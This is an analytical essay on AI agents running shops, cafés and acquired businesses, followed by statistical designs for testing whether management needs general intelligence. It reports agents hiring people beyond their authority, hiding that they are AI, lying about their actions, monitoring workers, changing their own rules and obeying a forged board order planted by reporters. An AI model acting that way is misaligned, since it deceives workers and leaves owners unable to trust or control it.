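Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The AI agent, Claudius, could now see what each item had cost, keep records of customers, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Humans still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared over several months. Even so, it could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

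Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose title was chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it and ask for approval of financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But while Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. In one message, Cash was off by about $64 when it stated how much more the shop had to sell to reach its quarterly target of $15,000. Some nights the two agents ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

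Anthropic suspects that the business started making money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise, so it had many of the same blind spots. Any company run by copies of one system faces this risk. A clear division of work helped this business more than a layer of management did. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts, many of which made a decent profit, and this let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

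Some of the new failures involved law and authority. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and Cash was ready to go ahead until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way, and Claudius announced that a man called Mihir had become the actual chief executive.

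Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to outwit the system. A forged document said that the board had suspended Cash's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Cash eventually accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

### Employing people

Andon Labs put its next agent, Luna, in charge of Andon Market, a shop with human staff that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Andon Labs signed the lease and then let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna decided to open a boutique, chose the décor, products, prices and opening hours, and found painters and furniture builders. It also interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two full-time workers. AI Directory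 reports that Luna did not tell the applicants it was an AI.

The two workers run the shop floor, and Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Luna made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna lied about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. No reliable figures for the shop's results seem to be public.

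The Stockholm café is better documented. It started on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona's brief instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also designed the menu and decided whom to hire. Human baristas make the coffee and serve the customers.

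Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into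 account.

By early May, the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore blamed needless supplies, but Republic World reports that much of the money went on one-off opening costs. Those costs less easily explain the later figures. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

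Sales have probably fallen a lot. The café took in at least $200 a day in its first few weeks, and ten purchases a day would have to average $20 each to match that. Many early customers came because they found the idea amusing, and the novelty may have worn off. Better ordering could not make the café profitable with so few customers. But many new cafés run by people also lose money, and nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison.

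One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, keeps a "wall of shame" for Mona's unnecessary purchases but considers it a surprisingly good boss. In an interview quoted in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he said that Mona communicates well and lets him give his opinion and add his own items to the menu, and that the café is a nicer place to work than others he has known. This is weak evidence against David Wilkins's doubt that people would feel heard by a machine, because it is one person's view from the first weeks of an experiment. Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is considered bad manners for an employer in Sweden. The baristas helped Mona as well, by noticing the missing stove.

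### Buying companies for an AI to run

Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a more ambitious trial in July 2026. It planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, put its AI in charge and double the revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported that humans would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes.

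Skyfall had practised on a theme-park game. One of its founders, Sam Pasupalak, told Forbes that the AI's success there had given the company confidence (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). In Skyfall's own published research, however, human players ran a simulated park several times better than agents built on other companies' leading language models.

By 9 November 2026, Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put Steve, a network of specialist agents joined to a simulator of each business, in charge of their daily operations. Skyfall said that two of them had run on Steve for over two months and the third for a week. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. Skyfall says the latter business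 had been shrinking for five years and has now stabilised. The third hasn't run on Steve long enough to judge the results.

The first business has therefore already met the target of doubling its revenue, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Skyfall supplied the figures and keeps the names of the businesses secret, so outsiders can't easily check them.
- A rise of 127.7% could mean going from $1,000 a month to $2,277, or from $100,000 to $227,700.
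- Revenue is not profit, and a company can often raise it by spending more on advertising.
- Skyfall AI measures the growth over a quarter but says only that Steve has run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

Steve also has less authority than the July plan suggested. A human owner sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, software checks the decision against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and review anything larger. Drexler expected a similar division of work. Skyfall's technical head, Kaheer Suleman, had already warned in July that people probably wouldn't want to hand real responsibility to an AI, and that humans should always keep some of it (reported in Swedish in Dagens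 PS's *Köper hela företaget*).

Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, but Tang Yu, a virtual executive at NetDragon Websoft, and a robot at Dictador held the title earlier. There is little public evidence that either made important decisions.

### Moving workers every three minutes

Amazon has tested software that takes over a much smaller part of a manager's work. Dagens PS reports that the software reassigned warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes, while human managers did everything else. The aim was to save up to 7 million working hours a year, or about 3,500 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each. It is unclear how long the trial lasted or how much time it saved.

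Internal messages showed that several warehouse managers asked engineers to turn the software off during the test because it ignored individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. One complained that the software couldn't tell a big, fast worker from an older, smaller colleague when assigning tasks. Amazon replied that the comments came from a few managers early in the test and do not reflect how the system works now.

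The managers had information that the software lacked, and Bowman's rules also do badly in that situation. Amazon could record how quickly each worker does each task, and the software might then assign people better than a manager who has to remember this for hundreds of them. But records from last month would not show that a worker hurt their back this morning. Employment law in many countries also limits how an employer may treat workers based on age or physical condition, so the company would need to be careful about using either.

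### What would fix the failures

Some of these failures came from poor tools or procedures, and some from a lack of general ability. Others came from the law or a lack of trust, so no increase in the AI's ability would have prevented them.

| Failure | Most likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Tools: show it what each item cost |
| Mona lost track of earlier orders | Tools: an up-to-date record of stock and orders |
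| Amazon's software ignored differences between workers | Tools: data on each worker, within legal limits |
| Two of Steve's agents kept handing the same task back to each other | Procedure: a third agent settles such disputes |
| Cash agreed to an illegal onion contract | Procedure: a legal check before unusual contracts |
| Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 product | General ability |
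| Mona bought canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | General ability |
| Claudius brought back discounts it had agreed to end | General ability, especially learning from mistakes |
| Cash accepted a forged board decision | General ability, plus a procedure for confirming who sent an order |
| Nobody knew who would be to blame if Mona's café poisoned a customer | Law |
| Owners would not let Steve act alone on large decisions | Trust |

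Project Vend provides some support for this classification, since Claudius did better once it had proper tools and procedures. Anthropic counted the required checks on prices and delivery times among its most effective changes. But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and its employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would have helped separate their effects.

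Anthropic also suspects that Claudius gave discounts to please customers, because developers train models like it to be helpful. A model trained to bargain harder could avoid this mistake without being more intelligent.

Simple fixes can stop an AI manager from repeating a mistake, but someone has to anticipate the next mistake or notice it afterwards. Andon Labs could, for example, give Mona a list of the café's equipment and a rule against putting canned tomatoes in sandwiches. People who think narrow tools are enough could argue that fixes like these can remedy even failures of general ability. In Project Vend, however, humans did most of the work of finding and fixing mistakes. They spotted that Claudius was losing money on cubes, worked out why and gave it a better tool. If a business needs a person to keep doing that, the person still has part of the manager's job.

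One of Steve's agents assigned a website update to another, which sent it back, and one of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Stanciuc reports that Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would step in. If Steve diagnosed the problem without human help, this is a small example of a system learning to handle work that nobody had listed. However, the account comes from Skyfall, and a task that goes back and forth endlessly is one of the easier faults for software to detect.

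### The distance from executive work

Cash's target of $15,000 a quarter is $60,000 a year, and the average company in Porter and Nohria's study had more than 200,000 times that revenue. Size alone does not make a job harder, but none of these agents had to deal with shareholders, division heads who disagreed, or a rival trying to copy it.

The trials have also been short. By November, Mona had run the café for less than seven months, and Steve had run its oldest businesses for just over two months. Strategic decisions can take years to affect a firm's results, so the benefits of a good decision by Mona or Steve might not have appeared yet. Most of the reported successes and failures concern stock, prices, refunds and schedules, which a chief executive normally delegates.

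Humans have also made most of the largest decisions. Skyfall's founders chose which companies to buy, and Andon Labs chose to open a café. Luna came closest to setting a direction when it decided what kind of shop to open. A human owner of the Stockholm café would by now be considering moving, converting or closing it. Andon Labs sees the café more as an experiment than a business idea, so it has a reason to keep it open even at a loss.

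These trials do not settle whether running a company requires AGI. Claudius, Luna and Mona all run on broad language models, so if one of them became an excellent manager, people would still disagree about whether a narrow system had done it. Their failures do not show that AGI is necessary either, because some came from missing tools and the earliest came from models that are now well out of date. Amazon's software is the only clearly narrow system in these trials, and it made only one kind of decision.

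## How the claim could be tested

The trials in real businesses show how well some AI systems managed, but nobody measured how general those systems were. A test of the claim must measure both in the same system. The hardness claim is false if a system runs firms about as well as the median chief executive for several years but fails a broad set of new tasks unrelated to business. The inclusion claim is false if a system meets a stated definition of AGI but fails at management.

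| | Runs companies to the standard | Fails to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Has general intelligence | Fits both claims | Refutes the inclusion claim |
| Lacks general intelligence | Refutes the hardness claim | Fits both claims |

One clear counterexample is enough to refute either claim, because each is about every system of a certain kind. Supporting cases prove much less. Even ten general systems that ran companies well would not prove the hardness claim, since the next system to do so might be narrow.

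The hardness claim is easiest to defend when it is about a general ability to learn, so the unrelated tasks should test learning rather than knowledge. They might include a card game with invented rules, a made-up language and a fault in an unfamiliar machine. Someone has to write them after the developers have frozen the software, or the system may have practised them. Ordinary adults should attempt the same tasks with the same practice time, to show what a normal result is. The system should also use the same harness for these tasks as for running the company, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness.

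The inclusion claim needs a limit on how long an AGI may take to learn the job, because failure in the first month would refute very little. One bankruptcy would not refute much either, since companies run by capable people also fail. To refute the claim, the system would have to do clearly worse than human managers across many firms, after the preparation the testers had agreed to allow, and for reasons other than legal restrictions or missing tools.

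### Agreeing the terms beforehand

The testers have to publish the pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise a defender of the hardness claim could dismiss a narrow system's success, and an opponent could say after a failure that one more year would have been enough.

The choice of measures also matters. Suppose testers compare AI-run and human-run firms on ten unrelated measures, such as profit, sales growth and staff turnover, and each has a 5% chance of favouring the AI by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ideally, a believer and a sceptic would write the test's terms together, because each has a reason to close loopholes the other might use.

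The testers also need a log of all human help that records who did what, whether the system asked for it and how much money depended on it. People take decisions away from the system when they cancel a purchase or rewrite its instructions after a bad month, but not when they sign a lease for it or tell it that the café has no stove.

Hours are a poor measure of how much people help the system, and so is the share of decisions they make. If people overrule 20 of 1,000 decisions, they have made only 2% of them, but those 20 might involve half the money at stake. Human chief executives also get advice from boards and consultants, so the human-run firms used for comparison need to log their help in the same way. An update from the system's developers counts as help, but notes the system writes for itself count as learning.

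### Replacing the general model with specialised parts

If a broad language model runs the furniture company well, that doesn't show how much of the model's breadth the company needs. Researchers could find out by replacing the model with specialised programs for pricing, purchasing and hiring, first in one task at a time and then in all of them together.

Suppose the company makes a profit of $500,000 a year under the general model. Profit falls by $10,000 if only the pricing program replaces the model, by $15,000 if only the purchasing program does, and by $25,000 if only the hiring program does, for a total of $50,000. If profit falls by $200,000 with all three programs in place, the extra $150,000 is the cost of poorer coordination. This comparison would measure how much the company's decisions affect one another, an effect that is only asserted in the argument for the hardness claim.

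If the company still met the standard after every part had been replaced, narrow parts would be enough for that company in that period. A large loss would show only that these parts were inadequate, because someone might build better ones. The parts must also fail the unrelated tasks when working together, since a set of services like Drexler's might not be narrow as a whole.

This test would be easiest in a simulated market, where researchers could replace one part of a manager as Yan and colleagues replaced whole managers. The choice of replacement can affect the result. When Yan and colleagues replaced managers with an inactive executive instead of their fixed rule, the estimated effect on the whole market changed direction for one of the eight models.

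Franchise chains come closest to this design in the real world, because hundreds of owners run similar businesses under one name. But the head office has already made most of the strategic decisions.

### Moving the system to another industry

A system that has run furniture companies well for years may have learned to manage, or it may only have learned the furniture trade. To find out which, researchers could move it to a freight company without retraining it. They would give it the briefing a new human chief executive would get and let it learn on the job, but its developers would not be allowed to change it.

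People also lose some of their advantage when they change industries, so the right comparison is with human executives who make the same move. Suppose furniture companies return 9% a year when the system runs them and 8% when people do. After both move to freight, the system's companies return 2% and the companies run by people return 6%. The system has gone from 1 point ahead to 4 points behind, a relative loss of 5 points.

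If the system's performance collapsed after it moved to a new industry, that would be evidence against the hardness claim. It would suggest that a system limited to one industry had run companies there to the required standard, and tests on unrelated tasks could confirm how limited it was. If the hardness claim is true, the system should succeed in the new industry. Success would be only weak support, though, because a developer might have trained the system on both industries.

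Language models are trained on text about almost every existing industry, so an unfamiliar one would be hard to find. Researchers could choose a kind of business that began after the model's training ended, or a trade that a new law has recently transformed. In a simulation, they could invent an industry, such as one in which goods gain value as they age, so that a manager who clears old stock loses money.

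### How much chief executives affect results

All these tests compare companies' results, which depend on much more than the chief executive. Researchers have argued for decades about how much difference the chief executive makes. They usually study return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of the value of everything the company owns. They estimate how much of its variation the year, the industry and the firm explain, and then how much more they can explain by knowing who was in charge. They call this additional share the CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put most earlier estimates near 15%.

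Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that these estimates largely reflect luck. He measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in American companies, then replaced the companies' returns with random numbers, keeping the same firms, chief executives and terms of office. The CEO effect still averaged 13.3% over 100 trials, even though no executive could have influenced the random numbers. After allowing for this, he concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

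Random numbers produce a false CEO effect because most executives serve for only a few years. The average of a few random numbers is usually a little high or low, so some executives look good and others look bad. With N yearly results, each category that researchers add to the model absorbs, on average, 1/(N − 1) of the variation in pure noise. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's exercise with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms and 3,627 chief executives. Distinguishing executives as well as firms adds 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 categories, so noise should produce a CEO effect of 2,228/20,347, or 10.95%, and they found 11.0%.

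Quigley and Graffin think Fitza drew the wrong conclusion from this. A standard correction for the number of categories, called adjusted R-squared, reduces the CEO effect to zero in the random data but only from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data. Fitza subtracted the entire random result, which removes too much. His random data are all noise, while lasting differences between firms and industries explain much of the variation in real returns, so there is less noise that could be mistaken for a CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which accounts for executives belonging to firms and firms belonging to industries. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

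Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. His original random numbers were independent, but real luck can last for years. A new chief executive may inherit a successful product or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, a safety recall. A statistical model can easily attribute the good or bad years that follow to whoever is in charge.

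Quigley and Graffin accept that their method does not rule this out, but they expect good and bad luck to cancel out over many executives. Luck does cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures spread, and luck unrelated to ability increases the spread. Their 21.8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points between chief executives. A standard deviation of 2 points in ability and 3 points in luck would produce almost the same figure, because √(2² + 3²) is about 3.6. The 21.8% therefore probably overestimates how much executives' ability matters.

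Illness provides different evidence, because firms don't choose when their chief executives fall ill. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's 10-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Employees were away from work for much longer than they were in hospital. Those who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

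Poor company performance might also cause illness, or executives might wait for a quiet period before seeking treatment. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore looked separately at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The findings were similar. The effect was larger in growing firms, in family-controlled firms and in industries with highly educated workers.

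This study shows that firms do worse when nobody can fully do the chief executive's work, but not how much better one chief executive is than another, which is what Fitza disputes with Quigley and Graffin. It also suggests a fairly cheap trial. When a chief executive falls ill, some firms could let an AI system stand in while others relied on deputies as usual. If performance fell less at the firms with the AI system, the system would be doing some of the chief executive's work that affects performance. A trial of a few weeks would not test whether it could set a company's direction.

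If Fitza is right, a narrow system could match the median chief executive's returns without showing much about executive judgement. That would still refute the hardness claim for this standard. A trial should therefore include a third group of companies that continue with their existing plans under a fixed rule. If those companies do as well as the ones with human chief executives, the trial is not measuring management.

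### How many companies a trial needs

Skyfall AI's report of one business with more than doubled revenue is a sample of one, with no similar business for comparison. The number of companies that a proper trial needs depends on how much returns vary. If σ is the standard deviation of annual returns and δ is the difference to detect, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)²

companies. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ. The formula simplifies to 15.68(σ/δ)².

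In Quigley and Graffin's data, the standard deviation of return on assets (σ) was 13.72 percentage points across their sample and 7.64 after they removed the highest and lowest 1% of results. The differences in the table are only examples.

| Difference to detect | Companies per group, σ = 7.64 | Companies per group, σ = 13.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 916 | 2,952 |
| 2 percentage points | 229 | 738 |
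| 5 percentage points | 37 | 119 |

To show that the AI system is about as good as a person, the testers have to rule out a shortfall larger than a margin they chose beforehand. The formula also works for this test, with δ as the margin, if the two groups really are equally good. Finding no difference is not enough, because a trial of ten companies would find no difference between almost any two managers.

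A test with a 5-point margin needs few companies, but the margin is far too generous. Without the extreme results, the average return was 4.6%, so a system could fall short by 5 points and make no money. Even a 2-point shortfall would be more than 40% of that average.

Removing extreme results reduces the number of companies needed, but it may also remove the disasters that the hardness claim predicts for narrow systems, so the trial should count bankruptcies separately. If 5% of human-run companies and 10% of AI-run companies went bankrupt, the trial would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

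The number of companies needed also depends on the size of the CEO effect, which is disputed. For a test meant to detect a manager who is one standard deviation better than average, (σ/δ)² equals 1 divided by the CEO effect, so n is 15.68 divided by the CEO effect. Each group needs 72 companies if the effect is 21.8%, and about 400 if it is 3.9%.

Watching each company for three years instead of one would reduce the number of companies needed by only about a third, to roughly 160 per group for a margin of 2 points. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel results, the variance between companies in a single year is about 61.8, in squared percentage points. About 29.8 of this comes from differences that last as long as the same person is in charge, and 32.0 comes from changes between years. Averaging over three years divides only the 32.0 by three, so the total falls to about 40.5. The saving would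 be smaller if luck often lasts for several years, as Fitza thinks.

Even a very large trial could miss the problems that matter most to the hardness claim, such as a pandemic. A pandemic affects every company at once, so a three-year trial of 160 companies is no more likely to include one than a three-year trial of a single company.

Even a large study can miss an effect. Bennedsen and colleagues' 2012 draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, covered 8,798 firms and found no significant effect when senior managers other than the chief executive went into hospital. The published version covered almost 4,000 more firms and found an effect about half as large as that of a chief executive's hospital stay.

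### Ratings of whole occupations

Trials of this size would be expensive, so people often rely on ratings of occupations instead. The two sets of ratings Colvin compared seem to contradict each other, since top executives ranked among the safest from automation in the OECD's survey but among the most exposed to AI in the later study. Much of the difference may come from how the researchers made the ratings.

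In the OECD survey described in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, experts rated how automatable about 100 skills and abilities were, rather than rating whole jobs. The researchers combined these ratings with records of what each occupation requires. Highly skilled jobs looked safer because they also need abilities that the experts thought machines lacked. Even in the jobs most at risk, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

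Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, measured something else. They used 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness, and crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each one is related to language modelling. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of these ratings:

exposure = Σ(Aⱼ × Lⱼ × Iⱼ) / Σ(Lⱼ × Iⱼ)

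Aⱼ is the rating for ability j, and Lⱼ and Iⱼ are the prevalence and importance of that ability in the occupation. Suppose a job needs only speaking, rated 0.9 with a combined weight of 3, and steady hands, rated 0.1 with a combined weight of 1. Its exposure is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.7.

The formula doesn't measure how well a language model can do the job. A chief executive's job can get a high score because it consists largely of talking, reading and reasoning. Telemarketers came first in the ranking, followed by university teachers of several subjects. Felten and colleagues use the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them. A telemarketer might lose the job to a bot, or sell more by using prompts from a language model. The same researchers published a longer study in April 2023, *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*,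 which also covers image generation and is probably the one Colvin described.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) does compare AI's abilities with what each job requires, across nine areas of ability, and calls the difference a capability gap. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, data entry clerks have a gap close to zero, while chief executives have some of the largest gaps. This is compatible with Felten and colleagues' approach, because a language model may do the same kinds of things as an executive without yet doing them well enough. Wealth Professional adds that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level on the OECD's scale, exposure would extend to parts of management.

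Even when a job is highly exposed to AI, firms will automate it only if the system can do the whole job at a cost they will pay, and if the law and the people involved allow it. The International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) also warns that exposure ratings vary widely with the method used.

These ratings are even weaker evidence about the hardness claim, because researchers assess each ability separately and then combine the results. A set of narrow tools could get the same ratings as a single general system. The ratings also do not show whether an executive's job needs an ability to learn beyond the abilities on the list.

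### A question for forecasters

Forecasting sites ask people how likely an event is and set rules in advance for deciding whether it happened. Public predictions about AI chief executives rarely have such rules, and no site seems to publish a probability that AI will manage companies to the standard used here. A question about when a large company will appoint an AI chief executive would be easier to settle, but it would measure only whether companies are willing to give software the title, as NetDragon Websoft has already done.

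A question that tests the hardness claim could read: "If an AI system that fails a test of general learning takes over at least 160 companies by 31 December 2030, will they do about as well over six years as similar companies run by people?" The following rules would settle the answer:

1. The trial includes at least 320 companies from five or more industries, each with 50 to 500 employees and several competitors. The organisers draw lots to decide which half gets the AI system. The other half appoint new human chief executives at the same time, so that both groups experience a change of leadership.
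2. Before the trial and again at the end, the system attempts 20 new tasks unrelated to business. An independent panel writes them after the developers have frozen the software, and 200 adults attempt them with the same practice time. The system fails if it matches the median adult on fewer than five tasks.
3. People may sign documents, do physical work and supply information for the system. In any year, they may overrule it on decisions worth no more than 1% of a company's spending.
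4. The organisers compare average return on assets in years four to six, because a new chief executive's effect can take three years to appear. If a company goes bankrupt, exceeds the limit on help or removes the system, it receives the lowest return of any company in the trial.
5. The answer is "yes" if the 95% confidence interval rules out a shortfall of more than 2 percentage points and the AI group has at most eight more bankruptcies than the human group. Otherwise it is "no".
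6. An independent auditor publishes the results by 31 December 2037. The organisers cancel the question if no such trial starts in time or the system does not fail the unrelated tasks both times.

Cancelling the question if nobody pays for the trial keeps doubts about funding out of the forecast. People who are sure of the hardness claim should answer close to 0%, and people who think narrow tools are enough should give a much higher figure. But owners would probably hand over 160 companies only if earlier, smaller trials had gone well, so even a sceptic might reasonably raise their estimate once the full trial began.
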